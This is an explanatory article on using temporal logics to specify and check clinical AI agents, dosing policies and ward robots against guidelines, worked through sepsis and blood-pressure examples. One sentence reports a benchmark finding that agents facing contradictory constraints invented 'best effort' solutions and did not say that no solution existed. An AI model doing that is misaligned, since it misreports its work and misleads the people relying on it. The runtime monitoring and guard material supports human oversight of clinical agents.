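# Temporal logic specifications for checking autonomous agents against clinical guidelines

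## Clinical guidelines, clinical agents and the idea of a checkable rule

A clinical guideline is a published set of recommendations for the care of a defined group of patients, such as adults with suspected sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Many recommendations concern order and timing, such as taking blood cultures before the first antibiotic or repeating an abnormal test within a few hours. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages that can state such rules precisely enough for a program to check whether a sequence of events obeys them. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 as a way to reason about running programs, and engineers later used it to check hardware and communication protocols. It has recently become useful in medicine because software and robots now choose and carry out some steps in care with some independence, and hospitals that let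 them do so need a way to check whether those steps follow the guideline.

### Guidelines, pathways and guidelines that software can run

A guideline panel, usually a committee convened by a specialist society or health agency, reviews the evidence on a condition and issues recommendations. Each recommendation specifies an action and the patients and circumstances it applies to, and most are graded by strength. In GRADE, a widely used grading system, "we recommend" marks a strong recommendation, meaning the panel judges that the benefits outweigh the harms for nearly every patient in the group. "We suggest" marks a weak one, where the benefits and harms are closely balanced or the evidence is limited, and well-informed patients might reasonably choose otherwise.

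The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2021 guideline for adults contains both strong and weak recommendations. It strongly recommends immediate antibiotics, ideally within an hour, for patients with possible septic shock or a high likelihood of sepsis. For patients with possible sepsis but no shock, it weakly recommends a rapid investigation and, if concern about infection persists, antibiotics within three hours. Giving antibiotics at four hours misses both deadlines, but this is a serious lapse for the first group and may be a defensible judgement for the second. The temporal logic formulas for the two deadlines look almost identical. Temporal logic has no built-in notion of a recommendation's strength, so whoever writes the rules has to record it separately and decide what a breach of a weak recommendation should trigger.

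A clinical pathway is a local, scheduled plan of care, usually derived from a guideline. For example, if a guideline panel recommends early surgery for a hip fracture, one hospital's pathway may schedule the scan for the first evening, the operation for the next day and the first physiotherapy session for the morning after. These set times make a pathway easier to check than the guideline, but passing the check shows only that an agent followed one hospital's reading of the guideline.

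Developers can also turn a guideline into a computer-interpretable guideline by rewriting it in a formal language that software runs on a patient's data. PROforma and Asbru, two such languages, date from the 1990s. A computer-interpretable guideline recommends the next step for a given patient. A specification is the formula or set of formulas that behaviour must satisfy, and it is used to check steps that a person or another system chose. It can therefore apply to an agent that never consulted the guideline.

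### Three kinds of agent

A language-model agent works inside the health record through tools, which are functions for reading results or placing orders. If a physician asks an agent to work up a feverish patient, it might read the vital signs, order a blood culture and a lactate measurement (high lactate can signal poor circulation), wait for the result and then order an antibiotic. Each tool call can leave a structured entry, so the agent's actions are fairly easy to reconstruct, but they are harder to predict because the same request can produce different sequences of calls on different runs.

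A learned dosing policy is much narrower and only maps a patient's current measurements to a dose. Developers commonly fit it to past patients' records by reinforcement learning, which favours choices that led to higher reward. In intensive care, such a policy might use blood pressure, lactate and urine output every four hours to set the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, until the next reading. Most rules for it concern quantities, such as how low the pressure may fall or how sharply the dose may change between readings.

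Ward robots also need rules about physical movement. A robot that carries medicines from the pharmacy cabinet to the bedside has to scan the patient's wristband before it unlocks the drawer, and it has to return to its charger before the battery runs out. One specification can include both rules, although only the wristband rule is about medication safety.

### A patient's trace and four operators

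All three agents leave behind a trace, the time-ordered record of events and measurements that is open to checking. Here is a short one for a patient with suspected sepsis:

| Position | Clock time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10:00 | sepsis suspected |
| 1 | 10:20 | blood culture taken |
| 2 | 10:50 | antibiotic given |
| 3 | 13:30 | lactate measured again |

Each event corresponds to an atomic proposition, a basic statement that is true or false at one moment. "Antibiotic given" is true at position 2 and false at the other three. Determining from real data whether a proposition is true at a given position is called grounding, and it takes more care than reading the table. If the agent placed the order at 10:30 and a nurse hung the drip at 10:50, someone has to decide which entry counts as giving the antibiotic.

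Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from atomic propositions, the usual connectives (¬ for "not", → for "if … then") and operators that range over positions in the trace. Four of them do most of the work:

- **F** φ, "eventually φ", holds at a position if φ holds there or at some later position. F antibiotic holds at position 0 because of what happens at position 2. At position 3 it fails, since the trace has no further dose.
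- **G** φ, "always φ", holds if φ holds at that position and at every later one. For a patient with a penicillin allergy, G ¬penicillin is the natural rule, and this trace satisfies it if the 10:50 drug belonged to another class.
- **X** φ, "next φ", holds if φ holds at the very next position. X culture holds at position 0.
- φ **U** ψ, "φ until ψ", holds if ψ holds now or later and φ holds at every position before that. (¬antibiotic) U culture means that no antibiotic comes before the culture. The trace satisfies it, and would violate it if the events at positions 1 and 2 changed places.

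X refers to the next entry in the record. If a nurse charts a temperature at 10:10, the temperature becomes position 1 and X culture fails, even though the care was the same. X suits the dosing policy better, since each position there can stand for one four-hour interval. The until operator requires its second part to happen at some point, so a patient who never has a culture violates the rule even if nobody gives an antibiotic. A weaker version, "weak until", drops this requirement and is used when only the order matters.

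Operators can be nested. G(suspected → F antibiotic) means that every suspicion of sepsis eventually leads to an antibiotic. A trace with no suspicion also satisfies this formula, because the "if" part is never true. A checker with only this rule would therefore report no violation for a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected.

### Why timing needs a formalism of its own

If the last two events of the trace happened twelve hours later, their order would be the same, so every LTL verdict above would stay the same, even though the patient would have waited nearly thirteen hours for an antibiotic. Guideline panels seldom mean that an action can happen at any later time. Stating the deadline requires a logic with time limits on its operators, such as metric temporal logic (MTL).

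Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEval*, give some reason to think that even a capable agent that can read the protocol for itself needs such rules written out. They ran six language models inside four commercial agent products, in 14 combinations, on 94 tasks collected from seven companies. Sixteen of the tasks came from healthcare, of which ten were about scheduling visits in clinical trials and six were about insurance and drug reimbursement. The average healthcare score was 38.6 out of 100. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, reached 50.06.

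In one of the scheduling tasks, the agent receives the visit rules of a late-stage lung cancer trial and a patient's screening date. It must compute the target date and permitted window for each later visit, then work out what changes when the patient comes on a different day. Lu and colleagues found that an agent that misidentified Day 1 got all the later windows wrong. The same kind of error can affect any clinical deadline, because each is counted from some event, called its time zero.

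Other errors involved dependencies between steps. Agents correctly determined that a patient needed a lower dose, but missed that the reduction first required a safety assessment with its own 48-hour observation window. They also failed to track adverse events across visits. A trial protocol may require documentation after the first event, a dose change after the second and withdrawal from the study after the third. The agents handled each event properly in isolation but treated every visit as independent, so they never escalated their response.

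A checker that examined these steps one at a time would have passed most of them. Temporal formulas describe the links between steps. The formula (¬dose reduced) U (assessment complete) expresses the missing precondition, a timed operator adds the 48 hours, and nested formulas can track the count across visits.

It is unclear how much of this applies to ward care, because the results come from trial scheduling and insurance rules. Lu and colleagues also do not report how often the separate protocol errors occurred. The models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now. The case for checking chains depends little on the scores, though, because a step-by-step check would miss such an error however rare it became.

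The study also found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 50.06 on healthcare in Claude Code but only 36.81 in Codex, a rival product, so testing the model alone would be a poor guide to the agent a hospital installs. In the procurement tasks, when the constraints contradicted one another, most responses offered an invented "best effort" solution instead of reporting that none existed. A clinical agent could face much the same problem when a patient has two illnesses whose guidelines conflict.

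### Before use, during use and afterwards

A hospital can apply the same formula at three different times, and each calls for different input.

Before an agent is used, there is no patient to observe, so the checker needs a model that describes the states the agent and its surroundings can be in and the moves between them. Model checking searches all the behaviours of that model for one that breaks the formula. If it finds one, developers can study that sequence of events. Otherwise, the formula holds for the model, but for the real agent only so far as the model resembles it. This method suits a dosing policy with a limited set of states and doses. Nobody can list everything a language model might write, so for an agent built on one, the search has to run on a simplified model of the agent or on the workflow around it.

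Checking during use needs a live feed of events and a quick way of grounding them. A monitor reads the trace as it grows and reports whether the formula is satisfied, violated or still undecided. At 10:20 in the example, F antibiotic is undecided because no dose has appeared in the trace yet, but one still may. A guard, which can block or replace an action, must also receive the proposed action before it takes effect. If the feed delivers orders only after the pharmacy has filled them, a monitor can still check them, but it is too late for a guard to intervene.

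After care has ended, the finished record can be compared with a formal version of the guideline, which is called conformance checking. It works equally well on care that people gave, so the same rules can apply to agents and clinicians. The check depends on accurate timestamps, but staff often chart an event some time after it happened, which can make timely care look late.

### Following the guideline and doing the patient good

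A trace that satisfies every formula shows that the recorded steps followed the rules, but not that the patient got better. A patient can get worse even when every rule is followed, or recover after one is broken. In a 2026 trial in Kenya, AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure, as the physician Rajiva Gupta recounts in Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. That trial was about diagnosis rather than following a guideline, but it shows how a better step early in care can fail to improve the outcome.

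Hospital clinicians regularly see patients for whom departing from a guideline can be the right decision. Panels write guidelines for groups, but an individual patient may have a second illness, take a drug that interacts with the recommended one, or refuse the treatment. A specification without exceptions for these cases will still flag the departure, and vague wording in the guideline makes the exceptions harder to write down.

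Checking the process is still worthwhile because outcomes arrive late and depend on much besides the agent's actions. For example, a patient may survive a dangerous overdose or die despite faultless care. A violated formula points to a particular step, often while there is still time to act on it. Trace checking cannot show whether the rule itself helps patients, so researchers have to compare outcomes between groups of patients to find out.

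### How far clinical agents have come

As of late 2026, clinical agents have performed well in simulation, but there is little evidence from routine care. Hindustan Times reports that MIRA, an autonomous system tested on simulated health records, made the right diagnosis in 87.8% of 311 cases, against 78.1% for physicians. Ardic (2026), a short review published in *Frontiers in Digital Health* in November, describes clinical agents as systems that plan towards a goal, use tools and adapt their actions to intermediate results. Most of the evidence it found comes from technical validation, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks, with relatively little prospective evaluation in ordinary practice. The review lists process-level safety, which temporal specifications address, among the unsolved problems.

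In the near term, agents that reach patients may act autonomously within limits that a clinician sets. UpDoc, which the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in 2025, gives insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians choose the targets and limits, and the system can withhold advice or direct the patient to seek help. Such limits would need little change to be written as temporal logic formulas.

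Professional bodies have begun to set conditions for giving agents wider authority. In June 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies under which AI should be an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker". Its framework of 13 October for agents that perform clinical functions is less restrictive. The central principle, quoted in Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The non-binding framework sets out four questions for healthcare providers: what function the agent performs, what evidence supports it and what happens if it fails, what it may do and under what conditions, and who is accountable for the results. The AMA advises providers to revisit the questions of evidence and authority often, using monitoring results.

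A specification could partly answer the question of authority, since it states permitted conduct in a form that a program can test. This is most needed when nobody is watching each step. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, notes that an agent working through several steps without oversight could cause significant harm before a clinician can intervene. Oversight also has limits. In an analysis of 52 studies that Hindustan Times cites, fewer than half of the human-AI teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately.

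Abu Dhabi's health regulator has gone further towards formal authorisation. Its AI Clinician Framework, which Global Times' *The Department of Health* (2026) reported on 22 October, ties an AI system's competence to the specific clinical activities it would perform and requires physician oversight at every level. The regulator has left the permitted activities, the evidence for each stage and the pass marks to later standards.

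## Which temporal logic fits which kind of clinical rule

LTL can express the order of clinical events, but not their deadlines, that a patient's blood pressure stays in range, or that a clinician could still have stepped in. Other temporal logics add these capabilities one at a time. Each addition tends to make formulas harder to read or harder for software to check, so it makes sense to write each rule in the simplest logic that can express it.

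### Order in a record that ends

Pnueli designed LTL for programs that run forever, but a hospital stay ends. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2014) uses LTLf, a version of LTL for finite traces. The four operators mean what they did for the sepsis trace, and "later" positions end at the last one, n. We write π, i ⊨ φ for "trace π satisfies φ at position i". Then π, i ⊨ F φ holds if π, j ⊨ φ for some j with i ≤ j ≤ n.

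An "eventually" that is still unmet when the trace ends is false. Under the rule G(operated → F physiotherapy), a patient who dies or moves to another hospital before the first session therefore causes a violation, although nobody did anything wrong. The rule needs to include these exceptions: G(operated → F(physiotherapy ∨ died ∨ transferred)). The trace also has to run until the episode of care ends. If software exports the record at midnight while the patient is still on the ward, every open obligation is counted as a violation.

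The last position affects other operators too. X φ is false there whatever φ is, because there is no next entry, so LTLf has a second operator, weak next, that is true there. On an infinite trace, G F pain_assessed means that pain assessments never stop recurring, but on a finite trace it holds exactly when the last entry is a pain assessment.

LTLf suits rules about order, such as (¬drawer_unlocked) W wristband_scanned for a medicine robot, where W is "weak until".

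### Looking back from an action

Many clinical rules are easier to state by looking back from the action, using three past-time operators. O φ ("once") holds at a position if φ held there or at some earlier position. H φ ("historically") holds if φ has held at every position so far. φ S ψ ("since") holds if ψ held at some position up to now and φ has held at every position after it. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) defines O and H using S, much as F and G are defined using "until".

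G(contrast → O creatinine) means that every injection of contrast dye, which can strain the kidneys, is preceded by a creatinine test, which measures kidney function. G(anaesthesia → (¬ate) S midnight) means that a patient given anaesthesia has eaten nothing since midnight. The past operators O (once) and S (since) add no expressive power to LTL, because every formula that uses them has a future-only equivalent when evaluated from the start of the trace, but that equivalent can be much longer. Past operators are practical for checking an agent because everything the rule refers to has already happened when the agent proposes the injection.

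Past-time temporal logic is poorly suited to follow-up rules. If a repeat creatinine test must come after the scan, a past-time formula can detect a missing test only at some later event, such as discharge. The rule requiring a creatinine result before contrast is also too weak, because a result from last year satisfies it.

### Deadlines

MTL attaches a time interval to each temporal operator. Each position i in an MTL trace has a clock time t(i) as well as a set of true propositions. F[a,b] φ holds at position i if φ holds at some position j ≥ i with a ≤ t(j) − t(i) ≤ b, and G[a,b] φ holds if φ holds at every such position. With a time limit on the past operator, the contrast rule becomes G(contrast → O[0,48h] creatinine), so a creatinine result from last year no longer satisfies it.

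*Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control Operational Procedures* (Luvini, Longo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of trace to check whether pilots follow spoken instructions. Its main timed pattern is the bounded response, G(α → F[0,δ] β), which requires a response β within δ seconds of every trigger α. A hospital could use this pattern to require a repeat test within two hours of a dangerous potassium result: G(critical_potassium → F[0,2h] repeat_potassium).

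Two details of timed traces can produce wrong verdicts when clinical records are checked. G[a,b] covers only positions that exist in the trace, so G[0,6h] ¬low_saturation is true of a patient whose oxygen saturation nobody measured for six hours, and a second rule has to require the readings. Luvini and colleagues allow two observations to share a timestamp, because independent sources can report at the same instant. Where nurses chart to the minute, a culture and an antibiotic can both be recorded at 10:20, and the verdict on their order depends on how the export software sorted them.

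MTL has no numbers other than times. It can use a proposition "pressure high", but 141 mmHg and 190 mmHg then look the same.

### Ranges, and by how much a trace keeps to them

STL, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, evaluates formulas over measured signals. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes it as LTL extended to use continuous signals instead of discrete sequences and to include explicit time limits. STL's atomic propositions are comparisons of the form f(x(t)) ≥ c, where x(t) is the vector of measurements at time t.

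Because the propositions are comparisons, a formula can have a margin as well as a truth value. The margin is its robustness, ρ. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, set out the standard recursive definition, which in slightly expanded form is:

- ρ(f(x) ≥ c, t) = f(x(t)) − c
- ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)
- ρ(φ ∧ ψ, t) = min(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)), with max in place of min for φ ∨ ψ
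- ρ(F[a,b] φ, t) = the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ between t+a and t+b
- ρ(G[a,b] φ, t) = the smallest ρ(φ, t′) over the same times
- ρ(φ U[a,b] ψ, t) = the largest value, over the same times t′, of min(ρ(ψ, t′), the smallest ρ(φ, t″) for t ≤ t″ < t′)

A positive value means that the trace satisfies the formula and a negative one that it violates it.

*Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* (Franchini, Mallardi and colleagues, 2026) includes a pathway, written for a proposed robot monitor, that can serve as a test case. A patient with high blood pressure takes pills at 07:00 and 21:00, and each dose should produce a response within 1 to 3 hours. The patient's blood pressure is measured five times a day, with a target of 110 to 140 mmHg for the systolic (upper) value. The accompanying one-day trace is an illustration, not patient data.

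The band applies at each scheduled measurement, so its formula is G(measured → (BP ≥ 110 ∧ BP ≤ 140)). For the 08:55 reading of 152, the part in brackets has robustness

min(140 − 152, 152 − 110) = min(−12, 42) = −12.

The highest possible score is 15, for a reading of 125 mmHg in the middle of the band. If the day's five readings were 128, 152, 134, 121 and 138, their scores would be 12, −12, 6, 11 and 2, and the G operator would return the smallest, −12.

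The way the monitor codes "measured" affects the robustness of the "measured →" part. An implication φ → ψ is shorthand for ¬φ ∨ ψ, so its robustness is the larger of −ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ). If the monitor codes "measured" as 0 or 1 with a threshold of 0.5, the formula scores max(−0.5, −12) = −0.5 at 08:55, which greatly understates the violation. Coding true events as +∞ and false ones as −∞ restores the −12 and keeps times without a reading from affecting the minimum.

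Franchini and colleagues describe the pill rule in words but do not write it out in full. A first attempt might be

G(pill → F[1h,3h] BP ≤ 140).

This does not require a fall. A patient whose pressure rises from 130 before the pill to 138 two hours later satisfies it. Ordinary STL compares the current value with a constant, and a fall is a comparison with an earlier value. Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, point to an extension, STL*, whose freeze quantifier stores the current value for later use. With b as the stored pressure and d as the smallest drop that counts, the rule becomes

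G(pill → freeze b = BP in F[1h,3h] (BP ≤ b − d)).

A monitor can also compute the drop since the last pill as a separate signal, which makes plain STL sufficient: G(pill → F[1h,3h] drop ≥ d). Either way, someone has to measure the pressure when the patient takes the pill, so one of the five daily readings should be taken then. Suppose that reading was 165 and d is 10. The 08:55 reading of 152 falls inside the response window and scores (165 − 10) − 152 = 3, so this rule holds, although the same reading breaks the band rule by 12.

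Five readings a day also leave long gaps. *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) lists missed events between samples as a practical limit of STL in digital healthcare. Its remedy assumes that a signal does not change between samples. That may be reasonable for a monitor that samples every second, but hardly for blood pressure measured every few hours.

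### Why robustness does not rank severity

Franchini and colleagues propose using robustness to rank alerts by severity, but the recursive definition of robustness gives little support for this. As Chalupa and colleagues note, each robustness value has the units of the quantity it compares, so a formula that mixes quantities returns a number with no direct physical meaning.

*Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) gives the example of a robot that must be beyond position 5 with more than 30% battery. At position 6 with 80% battery, the two conditions score 1 and 50, and the combined requirement scores 1. It would still score 1 with the battery at 31%.

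On a ward, the ranking can depend on the unit of time. If a monitor also scores lateness, a pill that is 30 minutes late scores −30 in minutes, which looks worse than the −12 for the pressure reading. In hours it scores −0.5, and the order reverses. The illustrative trace has a similar problem, because sorting by score puts a possible double dose last. The second pill, taken two minutes after the evening dose, scores −8, while the pressure of 152 scores −12 and a measurement cut off by a device fault scores −21.

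The usual remedy is to make the quantities comparable by scaling each one first, for example by dividing it by its normal operating range. The choice of scale is a clinical judgement about how many minutes of delay are as bad as one mmHg. The scores can mislead even within one unit. Systolic pressures of 98 and 152 both miss the band by 12, but the low reading may be more worrying for a frail patient on two blood-pressure pills. Chen and colleagues add that min and max cannot distinguish one brief excursion from repeated ones, so a day with five readings of 152 scores −12, the same as a day with one.

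### Choices and probabilities

The logics so far are evaluated on a single course of events, but some rules concern what could have happened instead. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson's CTL, from the early 1980s, is evaluated over a model of possible states and the moves between them. Every temporal operator in CTL is paired with a path quantifier, either A ("on all futures") or E ("on some future"). AG φ holds in a state if φ holds in every state reachable from it, and EF φ holds if some path from that state reaches a state where φ holds.

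Suppose a guideline offers surgery or radiotherapy for a tumour and leaves the decision to the patient. The rule that an agent must not close off either option early is

AG((eligible ∧ ¬decided) → (EF surgery ∧ EF radiotherapy)).

A rule that both surgery and radiotherapy must be available to a patient calls for a branching-time logic such as CTL. The LTL formula F surgery ∨ F radiotherapy means only that the patient eventually receives at least one of them. Checking the rule also requires a model of the agent and the workflow, because the record of a patient who had surgery doesn't show whether radiotherapy was also an option. Similarly, the CTL formula AG(infusing → EX clinician_stop) means that whenever a pump is running, a clinician can stop it in the next step.

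CTL cannot express some LTL properties, such as "on every future, the pressure eventually enters the target range and stays there." The nearest CTL formula, AF AG in_range, is stricter because it requires every future to reach a point after which the pressure can no longer leave the range.

CTL also treats a one-in-a-million future the same as a likely one. PCTL, which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson developed for systems with random behaviour, replaces A and E with a probability bound. A state satisfies P≤0.01(F≤6 hypoglycaemia) if the probability of reaching hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) from it within six steps is at most 1%. Suppose an insulin-dosing policy acts every four hours, and each interval in the model carries a 0.2% chance of hypoglycaemia. Over a day of six intervals, the chance is 1 − 0.998⁶, or about 1.2%, so the policy breaks the rule. At 0.15% per interval,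 the daily chance would be about 0.9%, and the policy would pass.

A PCTL verdict is only as accurate as the probabilities in the model, and it does not apply to a single patient, since one episode of hypoglycaemia neither proves nor disproves a 1% risk. Tools that monitor running systems have to estimate probabilities from data. *SENTIL* (2026) presents such a monitor for a probabilistic version of STL, with medical devices among its test cases.

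### Tying an order to its patient and drug

On a trace that covers a whole ward, G(ordered → F[0,1h] given) has an obvious flaw. If a physician orders amoxicillin for one patient and a nurse gives paracetamol to another, the trace satisfies the formula. First-order temporal logic gives propositions arguments and adds the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there is"):

∀p ∀d G(ordered(p, d) → F[0,1h] given(p, d)).

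A dose now counts only if patient p and drug d match those in the order. Luvini and colleagues solve the same problem in air traffic control, where a pilot's confirmation has to name the aircraft and altitude in the controller's instruction. Their propositions take the aircraft and altitude as arguments, and since a recording contains finitely many of each, they can avoid quantifiers by writing out every combination. A ward with 30 patients and 200 drugs would need 6,000 copies of the rule, but a monitor can create each copy when the corresponding order appears instead of creating them all in advance.

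Patient and drug together do not always identify a single order. If two physicians each order the same drug for the same patient, one dose satisfies both obligations. Adding an order number, as in ordered(o, p, d), separates them, provided the administration record includes that number.

Quantifiers can also range over measured values. Signal First-Order Logic can express that a signal settles near some level without fixing that level in advance. This suits a rule that blood pressure must become steady after a change of vasopressor dose. Chalupa and colleagues define a robustness for this logic. In their example, the signal must stay within ±0.5 of some level for 8 time units, starting no later than 10 time units after a trigger. The steadiest stretch that starts in time varies by 1.25, or 0.625 either side of its middle, so the robustness is 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125.

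### Counts and repeated schedules

Standard temporal logic is poorly suited to rules such as "five measurements in 24 hours". LTL can require five measurements by nesting, as in F(m ∧ X F(m ∧ …)), where m means "pressure measured", but it has no operator for a 24-hour window. MTL can put a 24-hour limit on each F, but each limit after the first runs from the previous measurement, so the fifth could come as late as five days after the start. On a trace with one position per minute, an author could instead list every set of five minutes in the day, but there are about 51 trillion of them.

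Franchini and colleagues move the counting out of the formula. Their monitor keeps windowed counters, and the formula only compares the counter with a number. Part of the rule is therefore in program code, where a clinician who reviews the formula will not see it. That part includes the choice of window, which can change whether the monitor reports an error. If a patient takes the evening pill at 21:10 one day, and the next day takes pills at 07:00 and 21:00, a rolling 24-hour counter reaches three and the monitor reports an extra dose. A counter that restarts at midnight avoids this false alarm but can miss two pills taken at 23:55 and 00:05.

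For rules about total time, Chen and colleagues add an operator to STL that holds if a condition φ is true for at least a given amount of time within a window. They have in mind devices such as the artificial pancreas, where episodes of low blood sugar may be brief but too frequent. With this operator, a common diabetes target, glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for at least 70% of the day, becomes a requirement that glucose be in that range for at least 1,008 of 1,440 minutes in total. For sampled signals, existing temporal logics can express such rules by listing every sufficient combination of samples, contrary to Chen and colleagues' claim that none can, but the list would be too long to read or maintain.

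Ensemble logics take another route and let formulas calculate with lengths of time. Zhang (2024), in *Temporal Ensemble Logic*, introduced the first of them to describe groups of patients in health records. It has three basic constructions:

- φₜ means that φ holds exactly t units from now.
- ◇ₜ φ means that φ holds at some point from now up to, but not including, t units ahead.
- □ₜ φ means that φ holds at every point in that window.

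In Temporal Ensemble Logic, lengths of time can be variables, and formulas can add them together and quantify over them. *Temporal Ensemble Logic for Integrative Representation of the Entirety of Clinical Trials* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to write the schedule of an Alzheimer's trial as a single formula, from consent through 24 weeks of treatment to the outcome assessment at week 38.

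Droste and Zhang (2026), in *Discrete Linear Ensemble Logic*, study the version in which time advances in whole steps, such as days. Their example is a protocol with a baseline measurement within four days of the start, a daily dose for fourteen days from the following day, and a review on day 28:

∀x (Startₓ → ((◇₄ Baseline)ₓ ∧ (□₁₄ Dose)ₓ₊₁ ∧ Reviewₓ₊₂₈)).

Because each window leaves out its endpoint, the baseline can fall on day x, x+1, x+2 or x+3, but not on x+4.

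On a trace with one position per day, MTL can express this protocol as G(start → (F[0,3d] baseline ∧ G[1d,14d] dose ∧ F[28d,28d] review)), so the new logic is not needed. MTL can also express a second dose exactly 14 days after the first, followed by a visit 7 days later, as G(dose1 → F[14d,14d](dose2 ∧ F[7d,7d] visit)). Li and colleagues seem to underrate MTL when they write that it cannot express this sequence.

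The ensemble logics are more useful when a length is unknown or repeats. Droste and Zhang give the example of a treatment phase that must last as long as the stabilisation phase before it, whatever that length turns out to be. Schedules are another case. Suppose a heart-failure patient must be weighed every second day, and extra weighings are allowed. The obvious LTL formula, G(weighed → X X weighed), goes wrong because one extra weighing on day 1 creates obligations on days 3, 5 and so on. In fact no LTL formula works. In Discrete Linear Ensemble Logic the rule is short:

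∀x (InCareₓ₊ₓ → Weighedₓ₊ₓ).

Since x + x is always even, this checks days 0, 2, 4 and so on, and InCare stops the check at discharge. LDLf, an extension of LTLf that De Giacomo and colleagues also study, can express the schedule too, because its regular expressions can step through a trace two days at a time.

Neither ensemble paper works through a count like "five in 24 hours", but the same arithmetic allows one. Start at midnight with one position per minute, and let End be true only at the following midnight. "At least two measurements today" is then

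∃i ∃j ∃k (mᵢ ∧ mᵢ₊ⱼ₊₁ ∧ Endᵢ₊ⱼ₊ₖ₊₂).

The variables can be zero, so the added 1 makes the second measurement later than the first, and the added 2 puts the end of the day after both. Five measurements need six variables.

Droste and Zhang prove that their logic is too expressive for any algorithm to decide, for every formula, whether some trace could satisfy it. Software therefore cannot always determine whether two rules written in it are compatible. Checking a finished record against a fixed formula is much easier, and takes time polynomial in the record's length. The logic also cannot express some counting conditions, such as a patient receiving an even number of doses before discharge. LDLf can express this condition, though few clinical rules are likely to need it.

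### Matching rules to logics

The table lists the simplest suitable logic for each type of rule. A real pathway usually needs several of them at once.

| Rule type | Logic | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | LTL on finite traces, with past operators where they help | G(contrast → O creatinine) | deciding when the trace ends |
| Deadline | MTL | G(critical_potassium → F[0,2h] repeat_potassium) | inaccurate or missing entries |
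| Range | STL | G(measured → (BP ≥ 110 ∧ BP ≤ 140)) | gaps between readings; mixed units |
| Count | MTL or STL with a windowed counter; an ensemble logic | five measurements in 24 hours | rolling or calendar window |
| Repeated schedule | LDLf or an ensemble logic | weighing every second day | little ready-made software for ensemble logics |
| Choice | CTL | AG(infusing → EX clinician_stop) | needs a model, not just a record |
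| Probability | PCTL | P≤0.01(F≤6 hypoglycaemia) | depends on the model's probabilities |
| Same patient and drug | first-order temporal logic | ∀p ∀d G(ordered(p, d) → F[0,1h] given(p, d)) | duplicate orders |

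## Turning a guideline sentence into a formula

Writing the formula is usually the quick part. Before that, someone has to decide what the guideline sentence requires and how each part of it appears in a patient's record. The worked example here is the rule on early antibiotics in septic shock, the form of sepsis in which the circulation fails. The current wording comes from Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the newest edition of the adult guideline. For adults with possible, probable or definite septic shock, they recommend antimicrobial therapy "immediately, ideally within 1 hr of recognition". A natural first attempt in MTL is

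G((suspected_sepsis ∧ shock) → F[0,60min] antibiotic).

It reads much like the recommendation, but it gives wrong verdicts for quite ordinary patients.

### Taking the sentence apart

The author of a rule can start by splitting the recommendation into parts and noting what each one leaves open.

| Part | In the guideline | What the author has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | strong recommendation, very low certainty of evidence | what a breach should trigger |
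| Population | adults with possible, probable or definite septic shock | how much suspicion is enough |
| Trigger | recognition | whose recognition, and which entry shows it |
| Action | antimicrobial therapy | which drugs, and whether an order counts |
| Deadline | immediately, ideally within one hour | whether 61 minutes is a breach |
| Exceptions | none in the sentence | death, refusal, transfer, earlier treatment |

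This guideline defines "possible" sepsis as moderate suspicion with another diagnosis also likely. Once a patient is in shock, possible sepsis is enough for the one-hour rule to apply. The proposition suspected_sepsis must therefore be true for three of the guideline's four levels (definite, probable and possible) and false for the fourth (unlikely).

MTL has no operator for "ideally" or "immediately". A dose at 2 minutes and a dose at 58 minutes both satisfy F[0,60min], but a dose at 61 minutes violates it. The evidence for the threshold comes mainly from observational studies, so the formula's cut-off is much sharper than the evidence on harm supports. A checker can partly compensate by reporting the delay in minutes next to the verdict.

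The action also covers more than a first dose, since Prescott and colleagues include broadening the treatment of a patient who gets worse while already on an antibiotic. For that patient, the next scheduled dose of the same drug should not satisfy the rule.

### Choosing time zero

The one-hour limit starts when a clinician recognizes the condition, but the record contains only signs of that recognition, such as a diagnosis entry, an acknowledged sepsis alert or an order for blood cultures. These can be many minutes apart, and clinicians disagree about which should count. The worked rule uses the first entry at which suspected_sepsis and shock are both true.

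The first formula doesn't say "first", which is its most serious fault. Shock can last for hours, and G applies to every entry, so each entry made during shock starts a new one-hour limit. A patient who gets an antibiotic at 10:45 and is still in shock at 14:00 breaks the rule unless another dose follows by 15:00. The trigger has to be an event, and a past-time operator can turn the lasting condition into one. Y φ ("previous") holds if φ held at the entry just before. With it, the author can define

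onset = (suspected_sepsis ∧ shock) ∧ ¬Y O(suspected_sepsis ∧ shock),

which is true only at the first entry where both conditions hold. A second bout of septic shock a week later then goes unchecked, unless the hospital gives each episode its own trace.

Some patients also have two deadlines. Suppose a physician notes possible sepsis at 10:00 in a patient without shock. The guideline's three-hour limit for such patients ends at 13:00. If the patient goes into shock at 12:40, the one-hour limit ends at 13:40, after the original deadline. The checker has to keep both rules active, because otherwise the shock would extend the agent's deadline by 40 minutes.

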